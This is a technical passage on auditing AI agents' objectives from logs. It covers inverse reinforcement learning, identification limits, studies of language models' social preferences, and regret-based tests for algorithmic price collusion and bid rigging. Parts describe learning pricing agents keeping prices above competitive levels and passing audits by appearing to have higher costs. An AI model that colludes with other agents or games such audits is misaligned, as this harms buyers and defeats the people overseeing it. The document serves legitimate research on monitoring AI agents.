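Rust developed a method for sequences of choices in 1987, using a manager's decisions about when to replace bus engines. An exact optimiser would normally make the same choice every time it was in the same situation, but real decision-makers vary. Rust therefore assumed that each action's payoff includes a random shock that the decision-maker sees and the researcher doesn't. If the shocks follow a particular bell-like distribution, called the Gumbel distribution, the probability of each action has the *logit* form

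$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\lambda Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\lambda Q(s,a')}}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's payoff, measured by its own objectives, from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing well afterwards. The *sensitivity* $\lambda$ measures how closely the agent's choices follow those payoffs. When $\lambda$ is zero, the agent chooses at random, and when $\lambda$ is very high, it almost always picks the action with the highest payoff.

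An auditor using Rust's method would take these steps:

1. Estimate from the log how likely each next state is after each action.
2. Guess the agent's objectives.
3. Solve for $Q$ under that guess, working through all the later consequences.
4. Calculate how probable the logged choices would be, then adjust the guess and repeat until that probability is as high as possible.

Solving for $Q$ again after every guess is slow. Hotz and Miller found a shortcut in 1993, which uses the fact that the logit formula can be turned around:

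$$\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = \lambda\,\big[Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')\big].$$

The auditor can therefore estimate the differences in $Q$ from how often the agent chose each action. If the objective is a weighted sum of known quantities, such as the agent's payoff and the others' payoff, the auditor only needs to add up their future values once. The shortcut is less precise than Rust's method because it starts from noisy frequencies. It also fails when an action never appears in the log, since the logarithm of zero is undefined.

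Both methods need estimates of the environment's transition probabilities, which cancel in importance sampling but not here. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, explains that the burden grows exponentially with the number of variables in the state. Rust's method is limited mainly by computing time, and Hotz and Miller's by the amount of data needed to estimate the transitions. For an agent that negotiates in text, estimating transitions means predicting what the other side would write next, which is as hard as building a world model.

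Adusumilli and Eckardt proposed two ways around this that use logged pairs of successive states instead of estimated transition probabilities. Kang shows that one of them can fail badly, using a two-state example where every payoff is zero but the estimates move further from zero with each update. The auditor would still need to know the consequences of selfish actions to solve for the baseline.

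Machine-learning researchers call the same task *inverse reinforcement learning*. Their standard version assumes the agent gets a bonus for acting unpredictably, whereas structural econometrics assumes it sees hidden shocks. Kang proves that the two versions fit any log equally well. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of inferred drivers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Transitions were presumably less of a problem there, because a road map shows where each turn leads.

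### Games with several players

When co-players also make choices, Rust's method would require the auditor to solve the whole game for every guess. Bajari, Benkard and Levin found a way to avoid this in 2007:

1. Estimate every player's policy, and the transitions, from the log.
2. Use these estimates to simulate the game, recording what the audited agent and the others get.
3. Repeat the simulation with different policies for the audited agent, while the co-players keep their estimated policies.
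4. Look for objectives under which the logged policy is at least as good as every alternative, or comes as close to this as possible.

This method depends on estimated transition probabilities throughout, because the simulations in steps 2 and 3 use them to generate each new state. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes later work on dynamic games by Bajari and colleagues, who also use estimated transition probabilities.

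In the server log example, let $k$ be the weight the agent puts on others' payoff relative to its own. The logged policy is worth $1.04 + 1.92k$ to the agent, always taking High is worth $1.4 + 1.2k$, and always taking Low is worth $1.0 + 2.0k$. The logged policy is at least as good as always taking High only if $k \ge 0.5$, and at least as good as always taking Low only if $k \le 0.5$. So $k$ must be 0.5, because an exact optimiser uses both actions only when it is indifferent between them. Bajari, Benkard and Levin's model includes private shocks, which allow other weights to fit the log.

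The auditor can then set $k$ to zero and solve for the best policy against the co-players' estimated policies. If the co-players would have adapted to a selfish agent, the auditor also has to infer their objectives and find a new equilibrium, and there may be more than one. The auditor may not be able to tell from a log of steady cooperation whether the co-players cared about the agent or feared retaliation.

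### Three explanations for one log

The server agent took Low 90% of the time. High gains it 0.4 and costs the others 0.8. Suppose High also has a cost $c$ to the agent that the log doesn't record, such as a fee. If future periods don't matter, the logit model gives

$$\log\frac{0.9}{0.1} = 2.2 = \lambda\,(0.8k + c - 0.4).$$

This is one equation with three unknowns, and very different agents satisfy it:

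| Explanation | Weight on others | Unlogged cost of High | Sensitivity | High if the weight were zero | Benefit to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs others equally with itself | 1 | 0 | 5.5 | 90% | 0.64 |
| Weighs others double | 2 | 0 | 1.8 | 68% | 0.46 |
| Selfish, with a hidden cost | 0 | 0.8 | 5.5 | 10% | 0 |

The last two columns compare the agent with an equally imprecise selfish one, since only the weight on others changes and the sensitivity stays the same. This is one way to build the equally skilled selfish agent an auditor needs to tell generosity from incompetence. Compared with an exact optimiser, the benefit would be 0.72 for the first two agents and −0.08 for the selfish one, which would do best by always taking Low.

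A longer log of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the 90% but would not help the auditor choose between these explanations. Another possibility is that the log pools ten users' agents, nine told to hold back and one told to take all it can. The agent might also be mistaken about the effects of its actions. If it believed that High reduced the others' payoffs by 1.6 instead of 0.8, a weight of 0.5 would fit as well as a weight of 1.

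Economists usually rule out mistaken beliefs by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that decision-makers know the true probabilities. In Rawat and Rust's tennis example, researchers instead start from the objective. They can reasonably assume that the server wants to win the game, so they can infer what servers believe about their chances with each type of serve. An auditor who knows neither an agent's beliefs nor its objectives can't use one to infer the other.

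### Varying the stakes

The explanations make different predictions when the stakes change. The table shows how often each agent would take High:

| Agent's gain from High | Harm to others | Equal weight | Double weight | Selfish with hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 50% | 32% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 90% | 68% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% | 19% | 50% |

With 200 periods in which the harm was 0.4, the auditor would expect about 100, 65 or 20 Highs. The random variation in each number is seven or less, so the auditor could easily tell the agents apart.

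More generally, if $g$ is the agent's gain from High and $d$ is the harm to others, the log odds of Low are $\lambda(kd + c - g)$. The auditor can estimate $\lambda$ from how the log odds change with $g$, and $\lambda k$ from how they change with $d$. Dividing the second by the first gives $k$, the weight on others, and dividing the intercept $\lambda c$ by $\lambda$ gives $c$, the hidden cost. This requires at least three combinations of gain and harm that don't all lie on one line.

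The auditor may not need to separate all three numbers. In this model, concern for others makes no difference when High harms nobody, so in those periods the agent behaves as its selfish version would in every period. This is why the zero-harm row has the same percentages as the "if the weight were zero" column of the earlier table. An auditor could therefore observe the selfish version's behavior directly in periods when nobody else was using the server.

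This works only if the hidden penalty doesn't vary with the harm. Suppose the operator penalizes the agent by an amount equal to the harm it causes. A selfish agent would then behave exactly like one that weighs others' interests equally with its own, at every combination of stakes. Losing reputation in proportion to the harm would have much the same effect. To tell the two agents apart, the auditor would have to know about the penalty or find cases where it didn't apply.

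The agent must also respond to the size of the stakes. *Outraged AI* (2025) compared people with four language models, including GPT-3.5 and o3-mini, that could punish an unfair division at a cost to themselves. People punished more as the division became more unfair and less as punishing became more expensive. The models punished much more at a split of 16 to 14 than at an even split, but their punishment then stayed about the same up to 20 to 10. The cost of punishing also generally affected them less. If the server agent reacted to harm like this, it would treat harms of 0.4 and 0.8 alike, and an auditor who compared only those two would mistake its concern about harm for a hidden cost.

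### Objectives that fit every log equally well

When actions have later consequences, even unlimited data and known transitions don't determine the objective. Magnac and Thesmar proved this for dynamic choice models in 2002, and Kang gives a proof in the language of inverse reinforcement learning. Take any payoff function $r(s,a)$ and any function $\Phi(s)$ of the state. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the payoff function

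$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s') \mid s,a\big]$$

leads to exactly the same behaviour. The agent gets $\Phi$ for being in a state but has already paid the discounted equivalent for moving there, so its choices don't change. If the transitions and the discount factor are known, these are the only payoff functions that fit the same policy.

In an extreme case that Rawat and Rust point out, an auditor can define the payoff of each action as the logarithm of how often the agent takes it. On the server, these payoffs are −0.1 for Low and −2.3 for High. The resulting model fits the agent's log perfectly and describes an agent that simply dislikes High. The model doesn't include others' payoffs, so it has no term for concern for others that the auditor could set to zero.

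The usual remedy is to fix the payoff of one action, called the *anchor action*, in every state. In the bus study, the anchor action was replacing the engine. With that payoff fixed, the choice probabilities determine all the other payoffs. Kang calls this a normalisation that doesn't restrict what the model can represent, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". They are concerned with different uses of the model. The anchor doesn't affect how well the model describes the logged behaviour, but a wrong one can lead to wrong predictions about behaviour in new circumstances.

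Even a fully identified payoff function would show only how much the agent prefers Low to High in each state. To estimate how cooperative the agent is, the auditor would also need to work out how much of that preference comes from concern for others, which requires records of both parties' payoffs and enough variation in the stakes.

The discount factor causes a similar problem. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) cites Rust's 1994 proof that the factor isn't identified without further restrictions. Suppose each High also lowers the server agent's own payoff in the next period by 0.5. At a sensitivity of 5.5, an agent that ignores the future and weighs others equally with itself would take Low 90% of the time. So would an agent with a discount factor of 0.8 that gives others only half the weight it gives itself. The second agent's concern for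 its own future payoff makes it look more considerate than it is. The 2025 paper derives restrictions on payoffs that are enough to identify the discount factor, including in dynamic games.

Logs reveal even less about the objectives of an agent that optimises exactly. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) notes that an optimal agent that doesn't randomise typically uses a single action in each state, and that this choice doesn't vary smoothly with its payoffs. If the server agent had taken Low every time and had no hidden costs, the auditor would learn only that its weight on others was at least 0.5.

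### Predictions that survive

An auditor may be able to predict selfish behaviour without knowing the full objective. Rawat and Rust report that Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues showed that some counterfactuals are identified even when the model isn't.

A known addition to the payoffs is one such case. Magnac and Thesmar's result implies that the payoff functions that fit the log differ only by terms in $\Phi$. Adding the same amount to each of them leaves those differences unchanged, so they still predict the same behaviour. An auditor could therefore predict how the agent would respond to a new fee, if they knew the fee's size relative to the random shocks. The same applies to removing concern for others, if the auditor knows how much that concern contributes to the payoffs in each state. Varying the stakes is one way to measure this contribution.

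Two agents that behave identically can respond differently when the transitions change. Suppose each High leaves the server depleted for one period, and both agents have a discount factor of 0.9. The first agent is indifferent to whether the server is depleted. The second gets 0.45 less from High than the first does, but gets an extra 0.5 in the next period if the server is depleted. That 0.5 is worth 0.45 after discounting, so both agents take High 10% of the time. If the operator then added capacity so that High no longer depleted the server, the first agent would still take High 10% of the time, but the second would do so only 1% of the time.

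*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that for any payoff function, there is another that fits the same behaviour but has arbitrary values wherever the transitions change. This is a serious problem when co-players would adapt to a selfish agent. Their reactions are part of the transitions from the agent's point of view, so a baseline with adapting co-players is unreliable because it requires a prediction under changed transitions.

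Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao and colleagues that an agent's payoffs are identified up to a constant if researchers observe the agent in two environments with sufficiently different transitions. An auditor might get such data from one agent working on two servers that recover at different speeds, as long as its objectives were the same on both.

The assumed distribution of the shocks also affects the answer. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) points out that researchers use this assumption twice, to estimate the objectives and to solve for the new behaviour. With normally distributed shocks, the selfish version of the agent that weighs others double would take High 67% of the time, compared with 68% under the logit model. The difference is larger for more cooperative agents. If that agent had taken High only once in 1,000 periods, its selfish version would be predicted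 to take High 85% of the time with normal shocks and 91% with the logit model.

### Agents that are still learning

The methods so far assume that the agent already knows how to pursue its objective. Nekipelov and colleagues assume only that it learns well enough to have low regret, meaning that repeating any single action throughout would not have served its objective much better. They look for every combination of objective and regret consistent with the log, and call these combinations the *rationalizable set*.

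On the server, constant High would have been better than the logged policy by $0.36 - 0.72k$ per period, and constant Low by $0.08k - 0.04$. The larger of these is the agent's regret, if it is positive:

| Weight on others | Regret per period |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.12 |

If the auditor assumes that regret was at most 0.04, the weight must be between 0.44 and 1, with no assumption needed about random shocks. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) uses the value with the lowest regret as its estimate, which here would be a weight of 0.5. The hidden cost is still a problem, because a selfish agent with an unlogged cost of 0.8 also has a regret of 0.04. *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (2019) extends the approach to agents with several unknown parameters. An auditor would need this extension to consider the weight and the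 hidden cost together.

Nekipelov and colleagues applied their method to Microsoft's auctions for search advertisements, where advertisers bid repeatedly, often using software. They found that advertisers commonly bid as much as 40% less than a click was worth to them. For some of each advertiser's listings, the regret was tiny, which is consistent with optimal bidding. For most listings, it was spread well above zero, which suggests that the advertisers were still learning. Methods that assume optimal bids could have misjudged how much a click on those listings was worth. Dropping that assumption loses little precision, since the error shrinks almost as fast as in comparable methods that assume equilibrium.

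The method suits auctions better than long relationships, because it holds the other players' actions fixed. From the 100 rounds with the tit-for-tat partner, the auditor would infer that the agent cares about the partner, when it might not.

### Ranges when optimisation is only approximate

*Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction* (Peysakhovich, Kroer and Lerer, 2019) examines how much a structural prediction changes if its assumptions are slightly wrong. The usual calculation assumes that the players were in equilibrium, that only one set of objectives fits the data, and that the new game will have only one equilibrium. The paper instead allows each player to fall short of its best payoff by up to $\epsilon$, both in the log and in the new game, and searches for the highest and lowest outcomes consistent with the log under this looser assumption.

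The researchers treat each logged action as a player in an artificial game. Each player reports an objective and an action for the new game. Its loss is either the regret of the logged action under the reported objective or the regret of the new action, whichever is larger. If the usual assumptions hold, the artificial game has one equilibrium, in which every player reports the truth. Finding the exact range is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for large problems. The researchers therefore use repeated approximate best responses, which may not converge.

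Their main test used 1,000 simulated bids from first-price auctions with two bidders, whose values were between 0 and 1. They predicted the seller's revenue if the auction switched to a second-price format, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. The winner's average gain in the original auction was 0.25, so an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 is a mistake of only 4% of that gain. Even so, the range of predicted revenue was far wider than the ordinary standard error.

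This is because small mistakes cost the bidder much less than they cost the seller. A bidder who bids $\Delta$ too low in the second-price auction loses about $\Delta^2/2$, but if everyone does so, revenue falls by $\Delta$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, bids can be 0.14 too low. Expected revenue is about 0.33, so this would cut it by more than 40%. Errors in the inferred values would lower revenue further.

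Estimates of benefit to others can be fragile for the same reason. A bidder's $1 mistake changes its own payoff slightly but the seller's or the rival's by much more. The server is a more favourable case, because a selfish agent gains a substantial 0.4 by taking High. If the auditor knows there are no hidden costs, a selfish agent whose payoff is within 0.04 of its best must take High at least 90% of the time, so the logged agent's benefit to others is between 0.64 and 0.72.

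The method requires a complete description of the new game, and Peysakhovich and colleagues tested it only on small, single-step games. They found that the range depended heavily on which objectives they allowed at the start. They also assume that a player's mistakes reduce that player's own payoff only slightly, though they acknowledge that people's systematic errors can reduce it a lot.

### Whether language models are stable optimisers

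*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) fits a structural model to Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each LLM played three social dilemmas of one to five rounds against a scripted partner. In a public goods game, contributions increased the players' total earnings but cost the contributor. In a collective-risk game, players could lose money if they contributed too little between them. In the third game, players shared a resource that could run out.

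The model assumes that the agent values an outcome at

$$U = w_{\text{money}}\,\big[(1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,y\big] + w_{\text{env}}\,z - w_{\text{gap}}\,|x-y|,$$

up to scale, where $x$ is its own earnings, $y$ the partner's and $z$ an environmental outcome. An altruism share $\alpha$ of 0.5 corresponds to weighing the partner equally with itself. Besides a sensitivity and a discount factor, the model includes the chance of looking only one step ahead, a tendency to repeat the last action, and the chance of choosing at random. Abels and colleagues varied the stakes deliberately, using 500 scenarios per game, and told the language models exactly how the partner would behave.

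The language models also made a set of one-off choices that economists and psychologists use to measure people's preferences. All three weighted the other person's money about as much as their own in these choices, but their altruism in the games was close to zero. An auditor who measured concern for others with a questionnaire and put the result into a model of the games would badly overestimate that concern. The scripted partners still did fairly well in two of the games, because preventing a collective loss or preserving the resource also benefited the language model.

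The fitted models had some predictive value beyond the game they came from. Abels and colleagues gave each language model 23 personas with defined priorities. They then predicted its choices in one game in two ways, using a model fitted to its choices in another game and an ideal optimiser that followed the persona's instructions. The fitted model was at least as accurate in most cases. Within each game, models that allowed for imperfect decisions also predicted choices better than models that assumed near-perfect optimisation.

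The estimates were much less reliable as measurements. Personas instructed to care only about themselves or only about the partner had average estimated altruism shares of 0.05 and 0.93 in the games, so the method can detect large differences. But personas meant to give money a weight of one-third or one-half had nearly identical estimates of 0.47 and 0.48. A persona told to care only about the environment had an estimated environmental weight of 0.98 in the collective-risk game but 0.42 in the shared-resource game. Abels and colleagues say that their method doesn't uniquely separate preferences from decision errors, even with far more variation in stakes than most logs would have.

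Results also depend on which form of concern for others the econometric model allows. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimated how much a version of Gemma disliked unequal outcomes in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a division of money and the other can reject it. Gemma gave up 0.45 points for each point it was behind and 0.54 for each point it was ahead. People usually mind being behind more than being ahead. If the server had one other user, Low would leave the agent a full point behind and High would leave it 0.2 ahead. An agent with these preferences would therefore take High, and an auditor using a simple weight on others' points would interpret that as selfishness.

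The logit model seems ideal for single-token choices because, as *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* shows, a language model draws a token by a rule that is mathematically the same as the logit formula, with the language model's internal scores as the payoffs. The researchers asked twelve language models to choose between investments with different returns and risks. All twelve were averse to risk and ranked the options consistently, but changing the order of the options, or adding a clearly worse one, could change how strongly they preferred one to another.

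Structural methods depend on that strength. If the server agent took Low 90% of the time with one order of options and 80% with the other, its estimated weight on others, at the same sensitivity, would be 1 for the first order and 0.82 for the second. The auditor could average over both orders by rerunning the agent, but a deployed agent's log usually has only one order.

Language models therefore seem consistent enough for structural models to predict some of their behaviour, but their objectives are not fixed. The personas show that instructions alone can move an agent from almost no concern for others to almost exclusive concern for them. An auditor would have to estimate objectives separately for each set of instructions, and some users' logs would be too short for that.

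## Testing for self-interest by estimating regret

An auditor can test for self-interest by asking whether an agent could have earned more by acting differently. The average shortfall is the agent's regret, which an auditor can sometimes estimate from a log alone. If the regret is zero, the agent did what a self-interested agent would have done, whatever it was trying to achieve.

The most developed audit of this kind is for pricing algorithms. Simulated sellers that learn their prices by trial and error can end up charging more than they would in a competitive market, without communicating. Assad and colleagues found that petrol prices in Germany also rose substantially where two competing stations both switched to algorithmic pricing. American courts generally require evidence of an agreement before they punish sellers for keeping prices high, and algorithms that learn separately leave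 no such evidence.

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose judging a seller by its results instead. They define a seller as not colluding if it responds to the market about as profitably as it can. Its prices may still rise and fall with its rivals' prices, because all of them may be reacting to the same change in demand. The regulator therefore passes a seller whose regret is low, and doesn't need to see the seller's program or its rivals' records. Because the regulator may not know the seller's cost of supplying the product, the seller passes if its regret is low for at least one plausible cost.

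### Calibrated and external regret

Suppose a seller with a constant cost $c$ per unit posts one of $k$ allowed prices in each of $T$ rounds. Let $x_t(p)$ be its expected sales at price $p$ in round $t$, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on its rivals' prices in that round. Its expected profit at that price is $u_t(p) = (p-c)\,x_t(p)$.

*External regret* is the standard regret of repeated games, averaged per round. It compares the posted prices $p_t$ with the best single price.

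*Calibrated regret* compares them with the best rule $\sigma$ for replacing each price with another, such as charging 0.60 in every round where the seller charged 0.66:

$$R_{\text{cal}} = \max_{\sigma}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_t(\sigma(p_t))-u_t(p_t)\big].$$

Calibrated regret is never lower than external regret, because one possible rule replaces every price with the same one.

Hartline and colleagues give an example in which only calibrated regret reveals a problem. Two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2. Each buyer's values for the two products are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A buyer picks the product whose value exceeds its price by more, or buys nothing if neither is worth its price. In equilibrium, the sellers charge about 0.50 and 0.55.

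Now suppose the first seller can tell when a buyer values both products at 0.50 or less. It charges those buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, while the second seller always charges 0.66. The first seller's average profit under different prices would be:

| Price for low-value buyers | Price for everyone else | Profit per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.178 |
| 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.177 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.191 |
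| 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.197 |

The second row shows the best single price. It earns slightly less than the seller actually earned, so the seller's external regret is just below zero and the seller would pass a test based on it. Its calibrated regret is 0.019, because it could have earned more by keeping the 0.30 price and cutting the other to 0.52. External regret misses this because the seller's extra profit from its private information was larger than the profit it gave up by not undercutting its rival.

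A regulator can use calibrated regret without knowing what the private information is. The two prices show that the seller can tell two groups of buyers apart, and the test checks whether each price was the seller's best choice for the group that got it. For example, a hotel in a business district could charge more on weekdays and still pass the test.

External regret can also fail when nobody has private information. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, construct a market in which one seller can lead another into charging more than the equilibrium price in a constant fraction of rounds. Both sellers earn more than they would in any equilibrium, yet their external regret shrinks to zero. This works when the seller being led uses one of a common family of learning algorithms that choose the action with the best record so far. Hartline (2026),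 in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains that such an algorithm relies on stale averages, so it can keep using an action long after it has stopped being profitable. An algorithm with low calibrated regret avoids this because it in effect starts a fresh record each time it switches to a new action.

If every seller has low calibrated regret, their prices approach a *correlated equilibrium*, in which each price is the seller's best response given what that price reveals. The sellers therefore can't all have low regret at their true costs while keeping prices above the equilibrium level. One seller can have low regret in a market with high prices if it responds well to a rival that keeps its own price high, but the rival would then fail the test.

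Both kinds of regret take the rivals' prices in each round as given. A seller that avoids cutting its price for fear of a price war may therefore have high calibrated regret even if its policy regret is zero. Hartline, Long and Zhang consider this behavior a form of collusion, so for their purpose such a seller should fail the audit.

### Estimating regret from one seller's log

The log must contain the price the seller posted in each round, the resulting sales, and the probability of every price the seller might have posted. The 2024 version of the audit also required the seller to have some chance of posting every allowed price in every round. Hartline, Wang and Zhang dropped that requirement because a competitive seller may have good reasons to avoid some prices. It may know that those prices would lose money, or it may prefer 2.99 to 3.00.

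Their refined audit has four steps:

1. Estimate demand in each round. For the posted price, divide the sales by that price's propensity, as in importance sampling. For other prices that had a chance of being posted, enter zero. For a price that had no chance, copy the estimate for the next lower price that did. If there is no such price, assume that every buyer would have bought.
2. Estimate the average gain from replacing each price $p$ with each alternative $q$. If $\pi_t(p)$ is the propensity of $p$ in round $t$ and $\hat x_t$ is the estimated demand, the gain is
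$$\hat R_{p,q}(c) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi_t(p)\,\big[(q-c)\,\hat x_t(q)-(p-c)\,\hat x_t(p)\big].$$
Take the best $q$ for each $p$ and add up the gains.
3. Find the cost in the plausible range that makes this total as small as possible.
4. Add an error margin $\delta$. The seller passes if the result is at most $2r$, where $r$ is the regret threshold.

The third step is quick even if the range contains infinitely many costs, because each gain changes linearly with the cost. It builds on the method that Nekipelov and colleagues used to infer advertisers' values, but works with a log that shows only the result of the price actually posted.

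The error margin protects buyers from sellers that reveal too little. If a seller hardly ever posts some of its prices, the estimates for those prices are unreliable, the margin is large, and the seller fails. With enough data, a seller whose regret is at most $r$ will probably pass, and one whose regret is at least $2r$ at every plausible cost will probably fail. Regret here includes the most that the untried prices could have caused. The test guarantees neither result for sellers in between.

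### Prices the seller never tried

Suppose the only allowed prices are 0.50 and 0.60, and a seller with a cost of 0.1 always posts 0.50. It sells to 40% of buyers and makes a profit of 0.16 per round. At 0.60, it could sell to anywhere from zero to 40% of buyers, because a higher price shouldn't attract more of them.

| Sales at 0.60 | Profit at 0.60 | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.15 | 0 |
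| 40% | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The log is the same in every row, so any deterministic estimator of regret must give the same estimate in each. That estimate can't be right in both the first row and the last, however long the log is. Hartline, Wang and Zhang use this argument to prove that no deterministic estimator converges to the true regret for all possible logs. A randomized estimator wouldn't help, because the distribution of its estimates would also be the same in every row.

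They therefore settle for an estimate, which they call *pessimistic regret*, that in a long log is at least as high as the true regret. They compute it by copying demand from the next lower price. This assumes the last row, which gives the seller the highest regret consistent with its log. An honest seller can fail this test, because if sales at 0.60 would really have been 30%, then 0.50 was the better price.

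The assumption is even harsher for low prices. If the seller could also have charged 0.40 but never did, the audit would calculate regret as if everyone would buy at 0.40, giving a profit of 0.30 and a regret of 0.14. Some pessimism is unavoidable, however. Hartline, Wang and Zhang prove that any estimator that reliably avoids underestimating regret must give an estimate at least as high as theirs in a long log. So no other audit could pass more sellers and still reliably catch those whose regret doesn't vanish.

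### Sixty-one million rounds

Let $\bar p$ be the highest allowed price, and let $\underline\pi$ be the smallest positive probability with which the seller posts any price. If $\underline\pi$ is the same in every round, the error margin at confidence $1-\alpha$ is

$$\delta = k\bar p\left(\frac{1}{\underline\pi}+1\right)\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2k^2/\alpha)}{T}}.$$

Hartline, Wang and Zhang give the following number of rounds as sufficient for the guarantees:

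$$T \ge 2\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{k\bar p}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\underline\pi}+1\right)^2.$$

With five price levels, a maximum price of 1, a regret threshold of 0.05, a minimum probability of 0.05 and 95% confidence, this is

$$2 \times 6.91 \times 100^2 \times 21^2 \approx 61 \text{ million}.$$

A seller that changed its price every second would need almost two years to produce such a log. A log of 1,000 rounds would have an error margin of about 12. Regret in this market can't exceed 1, so every seller would fail the test.

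Even 61 million rounds seems to be too few for the proof. At that length the margin equals $r$, but the proof requires a margin of at most $r/2$. Halving the margin takes four times as many rounds, or about 244 million. With a margin of $r$, a seller whose true regret is exactly $r$ would pass only if its estimate happened not to be too high.

The formula gives a log length that is enough even in the worst case, because its proof allows for the largest possible error in every round. A much shorter log might be enough in practice. For example, if half of buyers accept a price that the seller posts 5% of the time, 100,000 rounds are enough to estimate demand at that price with a standard error of 0.01. Hartline, Wang and Zhang leave a better bound as an open problem and suggest using the audit in online markets with very frequent sales.

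A seller can add random prices to make its log easier to audit, but doing so costs money. Under the 2024 paper's method, a seller would post a random price in a quarter of all rounds to give each of five prices a probability of at least 0.05. The paper's bound on the extra regret is then 0.25, five times the threshold. Reducing random prices to 5% of rounds lowers the bound to 0.05 but raises the required number of rounds to 1.4 billion.

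The auditor also needs the price probabilities, which logs of deployed agents usually lack. If the seller's policy changes slowly, the auditor can estimate them by counting how often each price appears in nearby rounds. Hartline, Wang and Zhang prove that this works given enough rounds. But in the same example, their formula requires about $10^{34}$ rounds even if no probability changes by more than $1/T$ from one round to the next. They don't yet have a way to test from the log whether the policy changed slowly.

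### Sellers that seem to have higher costs

The third step of the audit gives the seller the benefit of the doubt about its costs. Hartline, Wang and Zhang tested how much this matters by simulating the same two-seller market, with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 and 19 allowed prices from 0.05 to 0.95. Both sellers used *Q-learning*, which keeps a running estimate of each price's value and usually picks the price with the highest estimate. The sellers experimented in 1% of rounds. The researchers ran 100 simulations of a million rounds each.

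In most runs, the sellers ended up charging 0.60 and 0.65, above the prices of 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable equilibrium. The higher prices raised the first seller's profit from 0.159 to 0.169 per round and the second's from 0.114 to 0.122. Neither program included a strategy for colluding or punishing. The algorithm wasn't designed for a market with a rival that is also learning, so its estimates were inaccurate, and these errors kept prices up.

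The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail if the regulator knew its cost but pass if 0.3 was within the plausible range. This happens because a seller that charges too much looks just like a competitive seller with higher costs. When the rival charges 0.65, the best allowed price is 0.50 for a seller with a cost of 0.1 and 0.60 for a seller with a cost of 0.3.

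These results compare the estimate with the threshold without including the error margin. If the experiments were spread evenly over the 19 prices, each price had a probability of at least about 0.0005, and the margin at 95% confidence would be about 150. With that margin included, neither seller could have passed for any value of the cost. The simulation therefore shows what happens when the regulator is wrong about costs but has nearly perfect information about demand.

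Hartline, Wang and Zhang suggest that regulators investigate the market to narrow the range of reasonable costs. Regulators could also require the makers of pricing software to log the cost that each seller enters. For an agent selling a user's belongings, the equivalent of the cost is the lowest price the user would accept. An agent that sells a bike for $65 may look greedy if the user would have taken $30, but reasonable if the user wanted at least $60.

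### Screening for rigged bids

Economists have used a related idea to look for cartels in public procurement, where firms bid for a contract and the lowest bid wins. *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2022) studies 7,111 auctions for public works held by 14 Japanese municipalities between 2004 and 2018, and 78,272 held by Japan's national government between 2001 and 2006.

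They measured how far each bid was above or below the lowest rival bid, as a share of the buyer's maximum price. Very few bids lost by a tiny margin. The winners could therefore have asked for slightly more and still won, which is odd for a firm trying to maximise its profit.

This is suspicious whatever the firm's costs are. If a firm could raise its bids by 1% and win less than 1% fewer contracts, its average revenue would rise without raising its average costs, because it would have no more contracts to carry out. Competitive firms should therefore lose more than 1% of their contracts when they raise their bids by 1%. The only assumption about costs is that they aren't negative, so a firm can't explain the pattern by claiming high costs, as a seller could in the pricing audit.

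Firms could often have raised their profits by cutting bids, too. About half of the losing bids in the city auctions were within 2% of the winning bid. A firm that bid 2% less would have won about 4.5 times as many city contracts and four times as many national ones. That would have raised its profit unless its profit margin was below about 3%. This test does depend on costs, so Chassang and colleagues let the analyst set limits on plausible profit margins. They combine the tests for bid increases and cuts to estimate the minimum share of bids that were noncompetitive.

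The results fit what the authorities found. Japan's Fair Trade Commission investigated suspected bid rigging by four groups of firms in the national data. After the investigations started, the gap in close losing bids disappeared for the makers of traffic signs, bridges and floodgates. It remained for suppliers of prestressed concrete, who at first denied the charges and seem to have kept colluding for some time. The gap was also much smaller in auctions with low bids, where collusion is less likely.

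The procurement screens need different data from the pricing audit:

| | Pricing audit | Procurement screens |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions the auditor needs | One seller's | All bidders' |
| Result of an untried action | Estimated from random variation in prices | Follows from the other bids |
| Action probabilities | Needed, or estimated | Not needed |
| The firm's costs | The same in every round | May differ in every auction |

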